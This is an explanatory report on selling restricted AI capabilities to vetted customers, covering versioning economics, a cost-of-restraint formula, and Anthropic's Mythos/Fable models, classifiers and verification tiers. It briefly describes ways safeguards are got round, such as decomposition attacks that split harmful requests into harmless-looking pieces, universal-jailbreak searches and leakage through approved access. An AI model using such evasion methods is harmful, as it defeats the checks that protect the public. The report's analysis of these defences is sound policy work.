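# Selling restricted AI capabilities to approved customers: what it earns, how long it lasts and how it leaks

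## What withholding a capability costs, and how selling to approved customers reduces it

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build general-purpose AI models and sell access to them online. A model that drafts letters and repairs spreadsheets may also be able to write a working exploit (a program that uses a flaw in software to break into it) or guide a laboratory through work on a dangerous virus. A *restricted capability* is one like these that the model's maker does not let the general public use. Several companies sell restricted capabilities to customers they have checked. Anthropic, for example, sells one model in two versions, Claude Fable to the public and Claude Mythos, which has fewer limits, to organizations it selects.

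Selling a restricted capability to approved customers recovers part of the revenue a company loses by restricting it. The amount recovered affects safety as well as profit, because a company that loses a lot of money to a restriction has a continuing reason to lift it. Each approved customer also adds another way the capability can leak.

### One ability, two uses

Finding a flaw in a program is the first step in both repairing and attacking it. In *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, compared lists of attacking and defending skills and found heavy overlap. For example, an automated penetration test, which is a mock attack on a computer system, shows both the owner and an intruder where the system is weak.

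Biology has the same problem. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. Makers of a live vaccine must grow the pathogen it protects against, and the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure drop sharply.

The wording of a request often doesn't show whether the user intends harm. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of a user asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize. A vaccine designer may need the answer, and so may someone who wants a virus to evade the immune system. Anyone judging the question by its text alone will either refuse the vaccine designer or help the other person, which Wybitul calls the dual-use dilemma. Users can also invent an innocent context. In a decomposition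 attack, they split a plainly harmful request into ordinary-looking questions that each get past the filter.

This overlap is also why restrictions cost money. The people with the most legitimate use for exploit-writing or molecular design are professionals, and their daily requests look much like an attacker's.

### Withhold, filter or check

A company can withhold a worrying capability from everyone, but it then gives up all the income from that capability. OpenAI partly withheld GPT-2, an early text generator, in 2019 by at first sharing only the smaller versions. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) considers model size a very imprecise control, because the smaller models were also worse at harmless tasks.

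Or the company can release the model and filter the dangerous part, usually with a *safeguard classifier*, a separate automatic filter that blocks requests and answers it scores as dangerous. When the classifier in Fable 5 blocks a request, a less capable Anthropic model answers it instead. A *false positive* is a harmless request that the classifier blocks, and a *false negative* is a dangerous one that it lets through. To avoid false negatives, companies also block some requests that are very probably harmless. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users, because it thought a single misuse could be catastrophic. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier, and the number of biology-related requests sent to the less capable model fell by about 85% in its tests. By the company's own later judgment, most of what it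 had been blocking was harmless. The classifier continued to block requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design.

A filter applies the same limits to a vaccine designer and a poisoner, so companies check customers to try to tell them apart. *Vetting* means the checks a customer must pass, which range from showing a photo ID to proving that it has a security program. A *trusted access program* loosens a model's limits for customers who have passed. *Tiered access* is the broader practice of selling the same model with different limits to different classes of customer.

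*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) uses banks as a model for vetting customers. Governments require banks to "know your customer", which means establishing who the customer is and excluding known scammers. US banks must also report transactions above 10,000 dollars in a day, but the paper notes that some customers avoided these reports by spreading their transfers over several days and accounts. A decomposition attack similarly splits a harmful task into requests that look harmless.

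Wybitul argues that if a company offers verification only for requests it would otherwise refuse, honest customers cannot end up worse off, because they can still accept the refusal. That no longer holds if the company requires identification for questions it used to answer freely. As an upper bound for one field, Wybitul estimates that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would add some friction to about 0.85% of queries. For comparison, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, an earlier set of filters, wrongly refused around 0.5% of queries.

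### From structured access to differential access

In 2022 Shevlane coined the term *structured access* for lending out a capability without handing over the model. He defined it as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user, designed to prevent the user from doing harm with the system or getting around the controls by modifying or copying it. He starts from the idea that a model is both information, stored in a file, and a tool. He argues that information about how to do something can't be made partly safe, because anyone who knows enough to use a technology at all can use it for anything, and the developer can't take the information back. A tool's owner can lend it for some uses and not others, much as a keycard opens only some rooms of a building. So Shevlane favors models that stay on the developer's servers, where the developer can watch how people use them, change the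 rules, cap the number of queries and withdraw an ability that turns out badly. His early example is OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users reached through an online interface. His chapter suggests tiered access only in passing, in half a sentence.

Shevlane was mainly concerned with preventing harm. Three years later, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy emphasized who benefits. It defines *differential access* as shaping access to AI systems with advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage. The institute complained that developers looked at the bad uses of a capability and rarely asked whether important defenders could safely adopt it. Attackers may get similar abilities anyway, from stolen models, state programs or open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download and run). If defenders meanwhile go without, the institute calls the result an "offensive overhang".

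Its remedy is a sliding scale. Developers should promote low-risk capabilities to everybody and manage access to riskier ones customer by customer. At the far end, where a model could give small criminal groups the skills of a state's hackers, they should deny access by default and admit a select few. A sample scheme for the middle of the scale shows how fine the distinctions can get:

| Class of customer | Examples | What the model will do for them |
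|---|---|---|
| Keystone defenders | Makers of operating systems, security vendors, software suppliers | Nearly everything, including full automation of clearly malicious operations |
| Other trusted actors | Startups, smaller vendors, independent security researchers | Write proof-of-concept exploits, but not detailed plans for attacking a named target |
| Everyone else | The general public | Ordinary work, with dual-use security tasks blocked |

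*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) applies the tiers to whole models. Small teaching models would be free to download, while users of stronger ones might have to register, verify their identity and accept monitoring.

The institute acknowledges that checks require staff, slow down legitimate defenders, and favor well-funded organizations over water utilities, schools and hospitals, which are already popular targets for attackers and can often barely afford basic security tools. It also acknowledges that approved customers become valuable targets themselves.

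By mid-2026 the largest developers were selling restricted capabilities to approved customers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that both companies had settled on selective access, which lets them sell their most cyber-capable models while still controlling them. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, welcome these programs but doubt that access alone achieves much, since many defenders lack the people and money to use it. They put the cost of running Mythos at roughly 25 times that of smaller models. Similar programs developed more slowly in biology. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of which biology requests models refuse, recommends opening dual-use material to verified scientists under institutional oversight, and notes that nobody had yet systematically deployed the necessary verification.

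### Selling a worse version on purpose

Sellers were deliberately making inferior versions of their goods long before AI, for reasons unrelated to safety. In 1990 IBM released a cheaper laser printer that ran at half the speed of its standard one. According to the University of Groningen's *Damaged goods* (2017), *PC Magazine* discovered that the two printers were identical except for extra chips that slowed the cheaper one down. *Damaged Goods* (Deneckere and McAfee, 1996) named the practice and showed that it can make the seller and all the buyers better off.

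*Versioning Information Goods* (Varian, 1997) explains why software and data suit being sold in different versions at different prices. They are expensive to create and nearly free to copy, so a sensible price depends on what buyers will pay, which varies. The seller usually can't tell who would pay more, but it can offer two versions and let buyers sort themselves by choosing one.

Suppose a software firm has equal numbers of professional and hobbyist customers. A professional would pay 100 for the full program and 40 for a cut-down one. A hobbyist would pay 40 for the full program and 35 for the cut-down one. If the firm sells only the full program, its best price is 100. Only professionals buy at that price, so the firm averages 50 per potential customer. At a price of 40 everyone would buy, but the average would be only 40. If the firm sells both versions, it can charge 35 for the cut-down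 program and 95 for the full one. A professional then gains 5 from either version, so 95 is the most the firm can charge for the full program without giving professionals a reason to switch. The firm now averages 65 per customer, professionals pay 5 less than before, and hobbyists get a program they can use.

The trick does not always pay. McAfee (2007), in *Pricing Damaged Goods*, worked out the condition. Let $x$ be what a buyer would pay for the full version, $\lambda(x)$ what the same buyer would pay for the limited one, and $c$ the cost of supplying either. Selling both versions is profitable when

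$$\frac{\lambda(x)-c}{x-c}$$

falls as $x$ rises, measured around the price the seller would charge for the full version alone. The limited version has to lose proportionally more of its value for the customers who would pay the most. If the cut-down program in the example were worth half the full one to everybody (50 to professionals and 20 to hobbyists), the best prices for the pair would be 20 and 70. The average would drop to 45, and the firm would do better to sell only the full program.

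McAfee's ideal limited version keeps the basic functions and leaves out whatever the top customers need. A precise safeguard classifier happens to come close to this. When it blocks exploits, a customer who wants help with invoices loses nothing, but a penetration tester loses much of what they wanted from the product. An imprecise classifier makes a poor limited version because its false positives also make the product worse for customers who would otherwise be satisfied with it.

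Damaged-goods theory can also justify broad filters, because Varian's case for versioning is strongest when some customers would otherwise get nothing. Anthropic similarly defended its broad biology filter by saying the alternative was to withhold the whole model for weeks or months.

### Sorting by trust

IBM would have sold the fast printer to anyone who paid for it. An AI company with a restricted capability must sort buyers by trustworthiness instead of willingness to pay, and refuse some at any price. Those it refuses may be among the most eager, since a ransomware gang could well outbid a hospital. Of the methods Varian describes, vetting is closest to the student discount, where the seller relies on a trait it can observe. But a photo ID is weaker evidence of a buyer's intentions than a student card is of a small budget.

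The victims of evasion also differ. Sharp once sold a DVD player that could play European discs, but hid the button for this under the remote control's plastic cover. McAfee recounts that enthusiasts cut a hole in the cover to reach it, so Sharp stood to lose the difference in price between two models. If someone gets past an AI company's vetting, the loss may fall on a stranger whose network goes down.

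The last difference is who decides how bad the limited version should be. In Varian's model, the seller keeps degrading the cheap version until the income lost on it equals the extra income from the good version. A safety limit should restrict only what is dangerous, but a company that earns a premium on its approved tier has a commercial reason to restrict more than that, and outsiders would have trouble noticing. Shevlane conceded that developers with services to sell might be the wrong people to decide who gets which capability, and suggested that governments or independent bodies set the standards.

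### The remaining cost of restraint

The *remaining cost of restraint* is the income a company still forgoes, plus what it spends on checks, after it has sold the restricted capability to approved customers. A simple formula gives it:

$$N = sR\,[1 - v(1-f)(1+p)] + b(1-s)R + C$$

| Letter | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| $N$ | Remaining cost of restraint | 4.4 (the result) |
| $R$ | Total revenue if the company restricted nothing | 100 |
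| $s$ | Share of that revenue that would come from restricted uses | 0.05 |
| $v$ | Share of the restricted demand that can pass vetting | 0.7 |
| $f$ | Share of those eligible buyers whom the process puts off | 0.2 |
| $p$ | Price premium on the approved tier | 0 |
| $b$ | Share of ordinary revenue lost to false positives and access conditions | 0.02 |
| $C$ | Cost of vetting and monitoring | 0.3 |

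These figures are illustrative and describe no actual company. Out of a potential income of 100, restricted uses would bring in 5 and ordinary customers 95. Buyers worth 3.5 of the restricted income can pass vetting, but a fifth of them give up on the paperwork, so the company recovers 2.8 and loses 2.2. It also loses 2% of its ordinary income, or 1.9, and spends 0.3 on vetting and monitoring, which brings the total cost to 4.4. Without an approved tier, it would spend nothing on vetting but lose all 5 of the restricted income and the same 1.9 of ordinary income, for a total of 6.9.

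The tier recovers 2.8, or 2.5 after its own expenses. The company loses 1.9, about two thirds of that 2.8, on ordinary customers who never asked for an exploit. Halving $b$ would save 0.95, while raising the share of buyers who can pass vetting from 70% to 90% would bring in only 0.8. With these numbers, a company that wants to reduce the cost of withholding would do better to start with the classifier.

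Real values are hard to find, and some of the available figures are misleading. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reported that Fable 5's safeguards were triggered in under 5% of sessions at launch, but $b$ is not 5%. A blocked user still gets an answer from the weaker model and usually keeps paying. But a firm whose work triggers the safeguards every day may move its whole account elsewhere, including its spending on work that was never blocked. Access conditions, such as a rule that the AI company must keep copies of a customer's prompts, can also drive business away.

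Most of $C$ probably comes from the structured evaluations and continuous monitoring that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy thinks managed access requires, whereas Wybitul puts a one-time identity check at under two dollars per user. The premium $p$ can be negative. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt mention that Anthropic's and OpenAI's programs for defenders include usage grants, which amount to a discount.

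The formula also makes two simplifications. It counts revenue rather than profit, so it leaves out what a company saves by not running the model for customers it turns away. It treats restricted and ordinary income as separate, although a bank that gains access to a restricted model may well move the rest of its AI work to the same company.

### When restraint lasts

A restriction is likely to last while $N$ is lower than the cost the company expects from open release in harm, liability and regulation. If that expected cost were 5 in the example, the restriction would be worth keeping with an approved tier, where $N$ is 4.4, but not without one, where $N$ is 6.9. If the expected cost is far above 6.9 or far below 4.4, the tier changes the company's income but not its decision.

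The cost of withholding a capability should be compared only with costs that withholding it avoids. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic had to send senior technical staff to Washington to argue against an export control, even though it was already filtering its public model. If a government is as likely to penalize careful companies as careless ones, fear of regulation gives companies no reason to be careful.

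Selling a deliberately limited product depends on market power. McAfee points out that a competitive market would supply only the full version if both versions cost the same to make. Once a rival sells the unrestricted capability, both sides of the test change. More customers leave and $N$ rises, while one company can prevent less harm by holding back.

At least on paper, Anthropic must consider more than money. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in preparation for selling shares to the public, describes a public benefit corporation that must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated purpose of responsible AI development. A board with that duty could keep a restriction that fails the test, but the duty does not determine how much income the board would give up to do so.

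A restriction can also last too long. If we ignore the cost of vetting, a premium of about 79% on the approved tier in the example would recover everything lost on restricted uses, and a higher premium would make those uses worth more to the company restricted than open. The company would then have a reason to keep the restriction after the danger had passed.

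## Claude Mythos and Claude Fable: one model sold with two sets of limits

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model it had built for coding, and declined to release it to the public. The general-purpose model was also very good at finding ways to break into software. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* explains that a model that can understand and change complicated programs can also find their weak points. Anthropic could hardly remove the dangerous skill without losing the useful one, so it limited who could use the model.

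The chosen users joined Project Glasswing, a program for organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic picked them based on what they protect rather than what they would pay. Eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, launched the program with Anthropic, and more than 40 other organizations also got access. On June 2 Anthropic announced about 150 more, in over 15 countries and in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

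A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and gave its Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model. Three days after the launch, a US export control order forced Anthropic to suspend both models. Anthropic restored them on July 1, then released version 5.1 of each on September 1 and version 5.2 on November 9.

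### Same model, different filters

Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* quotes Anthropic's description of the 5.1 pair as "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards". The difference is the safeguard classifiers that screen Fable's traffic. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it set them to flag requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training a new model on another model's answers to copy part of its ability). A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8 at launch, answers flagged requests, and users see a notice of the switch.

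The cybersecurity filter is deliberately broad, covering exploit writing and the other stages of an intrusion, such as scouting a target and moving between machines inside a network. For version 5.2, Anthropic sends flagged security requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to the newer Opus 5. Developers who call the model from their own software have to set up this rerouting themselves.

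Mythos is the same model with some of these filters lifted, so the name refers more to a set of permissions than to a separate product. Anthropic can lift the filters field by field. At the June launch, it planned to give approved biologists a version without the biology and chemistry filters but with the cybersecurity filter still on. The Glasswing partners got a version without the cybersecurity filter but with the biology and chemistry filters still on.

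The published scores show how narrow the gap is for most work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* covers 14 tests. On ten of them, including all the coding and office-work tests, the company gives a single score for Fable, because the filters make no difference there. It gives separate Mythos scores on the other four:

| Test | Subject | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research by AI agents | 74.6% | 75.3% | 58.7% |
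| CyScenarioBench | Cybersecurity | not given | 76.3% | 67.6%, filters off |
| CVE Rediscovery | Cybersecurity | not given | 89.6% | 81.3%, filters off |
| De novo binder design | Protein design | not given | 85.1% | 82.6%, filters off |

The filters lowered Fable's score on the science test by less than one percentage point. Anthropic published no Fable scores for the last three tests, so outsiders cannot tell how much worse users do with the filters on. It did report one such comparison in June, in which Fable 5 made no progress on a set of offensive security tasks when it was set to refuse flagged requests instead of rerouting them.

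These results fit McAfee's condition for a profitable limited version, except for biologists. Fable 5 launched with such a broad biology filter that scientists who paid for a better model often got the weaker one, even when their questions were harmless.

### Keeping the restricted skill inside

The public model contains the restricted skill, so the filter has to hold against every subscriber. Before the June launch, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that defeats the filter on almost any subject. They found none in over 1,000 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress toward one in a short initial test. Anthropic conceded that it is probably impossible to rule out such methods. It aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could notice an attacker before the method spread, and it keeps all traffic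 on these models for 30 days to help with detection.

Mythos can leak through an approved customer's access, which has fewer filters, and outsiders used Mythos Preview without permission in April. On August 21 Anthropic began to offer the model's abilities in a form that gives users less direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is highest when a user can talk to the model directly and steer it. A user who can only receive a finished patch or a security alert has far less room to misuse it.

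Anthropic applied this idea to Claude Security, its tool for scanning a company's code for flaws. It runs Mythos in the background (version 5 at first, now 5.2) and returns each flaw with a severity rating and a suggested fix. Any business on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use it without becoming an approved Mythos customer. Anthropic is also working with security vendors to build Mythos into their products in the same way.

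In the formula for the remaining cost of restraint, this raises the share of restricted demand the company can serve and puts off fewer buyers with paperwork. But it sells only the defensive half of the ability, and flaw reports are still sensitive. If customers could scan software that other organizations run, the list of weaknesses would help an attacker even without an exploit. Anthropic intends the tool for code the customer owns, so the risk depends largely on how well it can enforce that.

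### What Anthropic charged and what it gave away

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text usually shorter than a word. They charge one rate for the tokens a model reads (input) and a higher rate for those it writes (output). The last column of the table shows the cost of a hypothetical job in which the model reads 10 million tokens of code and writes 1 million.

| Version | Date in 2026 | Mythos, per million tokens in / out | Fable, per million tokens in / out | Cost of the sample job |
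|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preview | April 7 | $25 / $125 | not on sale | $375 |
| 5 | June 9 | $10 / $50 | $10 / $50 | $150 |
| 5.1 | September 1 | $10 / $50 | $10 / $50 | $150 |
| 5.2 | November 9 | $8 / $40 | $8 / $40 | $120 |

Mythos has always cost the same as Fable. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) lists the two together at the same prices for both 5.1 and 5.2, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* confirms the latest figures. Version 5.1 kept the same base price, but Anthropic cut the charge for rereading text the model has already processed by 75%, which matters for agents that reread the same material for hours (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

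Approved customers often paid less than the list price. Anthropic promised Glasswing participants up to $100 million in usage credits, which would cover about 267,000 of the sample jobs at the Preview rate. The program had roughly 200 organizations by early June, so the credits averaged up to about $500,000 each. The company also donated $4 million to groups that work on the security of open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse and volunteers often maintain. It scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects on its own initiative, and in August it added a $35 million fund of credits for organizations that repair such software. Anthropic bills Claude Security scans as ordinary use, with no surcharge for Mythos.

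So the premium on the approved tier, $p$ in the formula, is zero at list price and negative after credits. Mythos can therefore make up for income lost to the restrictions only through how much approved customers use it. A seller who limited a product to charge more for the full version would not price the two the same. Equal prices are some evidence that the limits on Fable are for safety, and they also remove the commercial reason to keep those limits after the danger has passed.

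Anthropic may also have had little room to charge more for Mythos, because a large surcharge would push some buyers toward Opus 5.5. Approved security teams can use Opus 5.5 with reduced filters at $4 and $20 per million tokens, half the Mythos price. In the table of scores, the unfiltered Opus 5.5 is only eight or nine points behind Mythos 5.2 on the security tests and less than three points behind on protein design.

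The price per token is also a poor guide to the cost of a finished job. Franzen reports that on one coding test Fable 5.2 averaged $6.72 per task at a moderately high effort setting, while Opus 5.5 needed $12.82 at its highest setting for almost the same score. At its own highest setting, Fable averaged $44.70 and scored lower than at the setting below. How long the model works on a problem can affect a customer's bill more than a 20% or 30% premium would.

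### What the partners found

Early results suggest the approved tier delivered enough to give customers a reason to stay once their credits ran out. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May 22, reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 software flaws of high or critical severity, with most partners finding hundreds each. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's traffic infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

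These numbers come from Anthropic and its partners, who all have some interest in high totals. Anthropic's scan of open-source projects is easier to check because outside firms reviewed part of it. Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, examined 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and 1,094 (62.4%) to be as serious as the model had estimated. So the model rarely reports a flaw that isn't real, but it often overstates severity. If the partners' total of 10,000 relies on the model's own ratings, applying the same 62.4% rate would reduce it to about 6,000.

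Repairs have come much more slowly. As of May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, which had fixed 97, according to its public dashboard as quoted in a security mailing list message (Openwall, 2026). About five months after the program began, the security company VulnCheck put the total at 26,153 findings, of which 2,736 had reached Anthropic's public disclosure ledger and 202 were fixed. That total is close to the 23,019 from the open-source scan in May, so it probably continues that count and leaves out what partners found in their own code.

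Neglect does not explain the whole gap. Maintainers have 90 days to fix a flaw before Anthropic publishes it, and some repair code without announcing it. But Anthropic accepted that the main limit is now people. Some volunteer maintainers asked it to slow down because they could not write fixes fast enough. This weakens the case for restriction a little, since Anthropic withheld the model to give defenders time, and the time helps them only as far as they can turn findings into repairs. Companies fixing their own code did better. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security used a public model to patch over 2,100 flaws.

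### Revenue while the model was off the market

Anthropic's best quarter up to then is evidence against the view that withholding Mythos cost the company dearly. Lipschultz and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter*, based on documents for prospective investors, that Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion from April to June 2026, against $4.73 billion in the previous quarter and $787 million a year earlier. The company also reported positive adjusted operating income, meaning a profit from running the business after certain exclusions.

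For nine of those thirteen weeks, the public could not buy a Mythos-class model. Fable 5 was then on sale for three days before the export order, so almost all of the quarter's revenue must have come from older models. Anthropic could evidently afford to hold back its Mythos-class models. Even if partners had used all $100 million in credits that quarter, the credits would equal less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue.

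It is harder to say whether the restraint cost Anthropic much revenue. A public release of Mythos might have added another billion dollars, but outsiders couldn't have detected that in a total that had already more than doubled. Revenue was also climbing steeply before anyone outside the company had the model. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, reported an annual run rate (recent income scaled up to a full year) of $30 billion in early April, which implied a 58% jump in March.

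The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* attributes the growth partly to the restricted model and partly to demand for Claude's coding skills. Direct sales of Mythos Preview can't have contributed much. Revenue rose by about $6.8 billion from the previous quarter. For the model to account for even a tenth of that, the first 50 or so partners would have had to pay about $13.5 million each, on top of their free credits. Its reputation may have brought in customers for other models, but that effect is much harder to measure.

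Anthropic's quarterly totals can't show whether restricting one model raised or lowered revenue, because too much else was happening at the same time. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts revenue from July to September at $16.8 billion, 45% above the quarter before. Fable was on sale for that whole period, yet Anthropic appears to have grown faster while it was withholding the model. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, attributes the slower growth to customers' dislike of several Opus models, a strong competitor from OpenAI, and trouble with businesses over Fable's data-retention rule.

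### Marketing, or a shortage of computers

Some outsiders doubted that safety was the whole reason for holding Mythos back. Paulo Shakarian, a professor of artificial intelligence at Syracuse University, told Nolan that Project Glasswing was both responsible and good brand-building, because it would appeal to the chief security officers who influence what large companies buy. Richard Whaling of Charlemagne Labs, a security startup, shared Anthropic's concern about misuse but suspected that the company also lacked enough computers to serve such a large model to everyone.

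Whaling had some good evidence, and more came later. The Preview cost about five times as much as Opus, which fits a model that is expensive to run, and Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt's estimate also suggests high running costs. Anthropic was plainly short of computers in June. When Fable 5 came out, the company included it in subscription plans for only two weeks, after which subscribers would have to pay by use until there was enough capacity.

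Anthropic's reply is that inadequate filters had prevented a public release. In its May 22 update, it wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. When Fable 5 appeared, Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Nolan (2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*) that the release was "very much due to" greater confidence in those safeguards.

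The timing raises doubts about that account. On June 2 Anthropic said it had yet to develop the necessary safeguards, and a week later it declared them robust enough for a general release. The launch also came just over a week after the company confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. The June 2 post called for filters that were both strong and precise, while the Fable 5 filters were strong but deliberately imprecise. One reading is that Anthropic could release the model sooner once it accepted blocking a great many harmless questions, especially in biology. That was partly a commercial decision, since it inconvenienced some customers in exchange for earlier sales to all the others.

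A shortage of computers could explain why the public waited from April to June, but not what Anthropic has done since. Fable and Mythos are the same model, so a request costs about the same to serve with the filters on or off. A company trying only to save capacity would raise prices or cap use, as Anthropic did with its subscribers. It would have no reason to check whether a customer is a hospital or a security firm, and it wouldn't choose a filter that annoyed paying customers.

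The marketing and safety views are compatible. Good publicity lowers the remaining cost of restraint whatever the company's motive, which makes restraint easier to keep up. The publicity may not last, though, because withholding a model draws this kind of attention only while it is unusual, and the praise from security officers depends on partners continuing to find flaws that other tools miss.

### Which recovered more revenue

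Fable, the filtered public version, almost certainly earned far more than Mythos, the approved tier. Fewer than 5% of sessions triggered Fable's safeguards at launch. If income is proportional to sessions, Fable keeps at least 95% of what an unrestricted public model would have earned. Sales of Mythos could recover only the remaining 5% or less, and Anthropic still earns some of that from rerouted requests.

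The 5% figure understates demand for the blocked uses because it covers people who chose Fable knowing its limits, and a penetration-testing firm had little reason to sign up. Security work can also use many tokens, since it involves reading whole codebases. But the ranking would reverse only if customers wanted to spend more on the blocked uses than on everything else the model does, and if approved buyers made up nearly all of that spending. The first condition is unlikely to hold because coding is Anthropic's main source of demand.

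The second condition did not hold in the early months. In June, Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security abilities, but it had approved only about 200 organizations. Even if only 200,000 needed them, the program would have reached one in a thousand, although those approved included some of the largest technology companies. The three levels of vetting in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and the Claude Security scans have since widened access.

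*Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article on a later Anthropic model, lists what longtime users disliked about Fable 5: rerouted answers to harmless science questions, a high price, exclusion from most subscriptions and the retention rule. Only the rerouting was a direct effect of the filter, and Anthropic reduced it in August when it retrained the biology classifier. Some dissatisfied users could move to the new Opus, which kept their spending with Anthropic.

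These accounts lack several numbers needed for a proper estimate. The quarterly totals combine all models, so they do not separate Mythos income from Fable income. No source gives how much of the $100 million in credits the partners used or how many kept paying afterward. Fallback rates leave out people who canceled or never signed up. No source gives the number of customers who took an Enterprise plan to get Mythos scans, or who moved other work to Anthropic because they had joined Glasswing. If the approved tier earned much more than its direct sales suggest, that other work is the most likely reason.

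If the ranking is right, the filter has done more than the approved tier to help Anthropic afford the restriction. Total withholding lasted nine weeks, while the limits on Fable's cybersecurity skills have lasted through three versions since June. Those limits cost Anthropic little revenue from the programmers who buy most of its product. Competitors are likely to put more pressure on the limits than these customers do. In June Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards.

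## Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program: who gets in and on what terms

Anthropic hand-picked the members of Project Glasswing, but everyone else who wants fewer limits for security work has to apply to its Cyber Verification Program. The program began in April 2026 alongside the Opus 4.7 model. At first it had a single level of access and loosened the filters on Opus and Sonnet models but not on Mythos. On October 6 Anthropic merged the program with Glasswing, whose partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026).

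The merged program has three tiers, and every tier includes Mythos. Even an individual bug hunter on a paid personal plan can now apply for it, but how much Mythos will do now depends on the customer's tier.

### Three tiers

Programmers don't need the program to review their own code, patch known flaws or sort security alerts, because the public models do all of that. But Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the filters on those models "block most cyber work". The terms in the table come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a help page for applicants. A red team is a group that attacks an organization's systems, with its permission, to find weaknesses before a criminal does.

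| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorized penetration tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
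| Plans | All paid plans | Enterprise and API | Enterprise and API |
| Users | No default limit (an individual's approval covers only that person) | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Anthropic tested its filters at different access levels with CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that the filters stopped the public model at the first prompt every time. They stopped 46 of 50 attempts with Defense Access and none with Red Team Access. The model completed 34 of the 50 attempts with Red Team Access, as many as it did with no safeguards.

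So a penetration tester who reaches the Red Team tier gets close to the full product, at least on these tasks. The result is much less useful to Defense customers, who mostly want help with malware and suspicious log files, because a test made up of attacks can't measure how often the filter interrupts that work by mistake.

### Applying

An administrator submits one application for the whole organization, and the approval doesn't carry over to the company's other Claude accounts. The applicant shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization also gives its legal name, address and registration number, and describes what its security team does. Beyond that, an organization seeking Defense Access has to attest to little more than two basic login rules.

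Red Team Access requires evidence that outsiders can check. A company with its own red team must prove that it runs a security program, for example with a current security certificate, the cybersecurity section of its annual report, or a bug bounty (payments to outsiders who report flaws) that has run for at least a year. It must also name the team's leader, give the team's approximate size, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Finally, it must provide one piece of evidence about the testers, such as professional certifications, published research or a redacted test report.

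Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they are authorized to test systems of this importance and list what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each applicant "in collaboration with the US government", but doesn't say which agency is involved or what happens if the two disagree. Former Glasswing members move into this tier without a new review for current models. Running critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, doesn't by itself qualify a company, and Anthropic steers most of these operators to Defense Access.

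According to the earlier October version of its help page, Anthropic may turn away organizations whose main business lies outside defense or whose identity it can't confirm. It also considers whether local law could force an organization to hand over access, and it is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Some of those firms would probably pay well for exploit-writing, so this caution costs Anthropic revenue.

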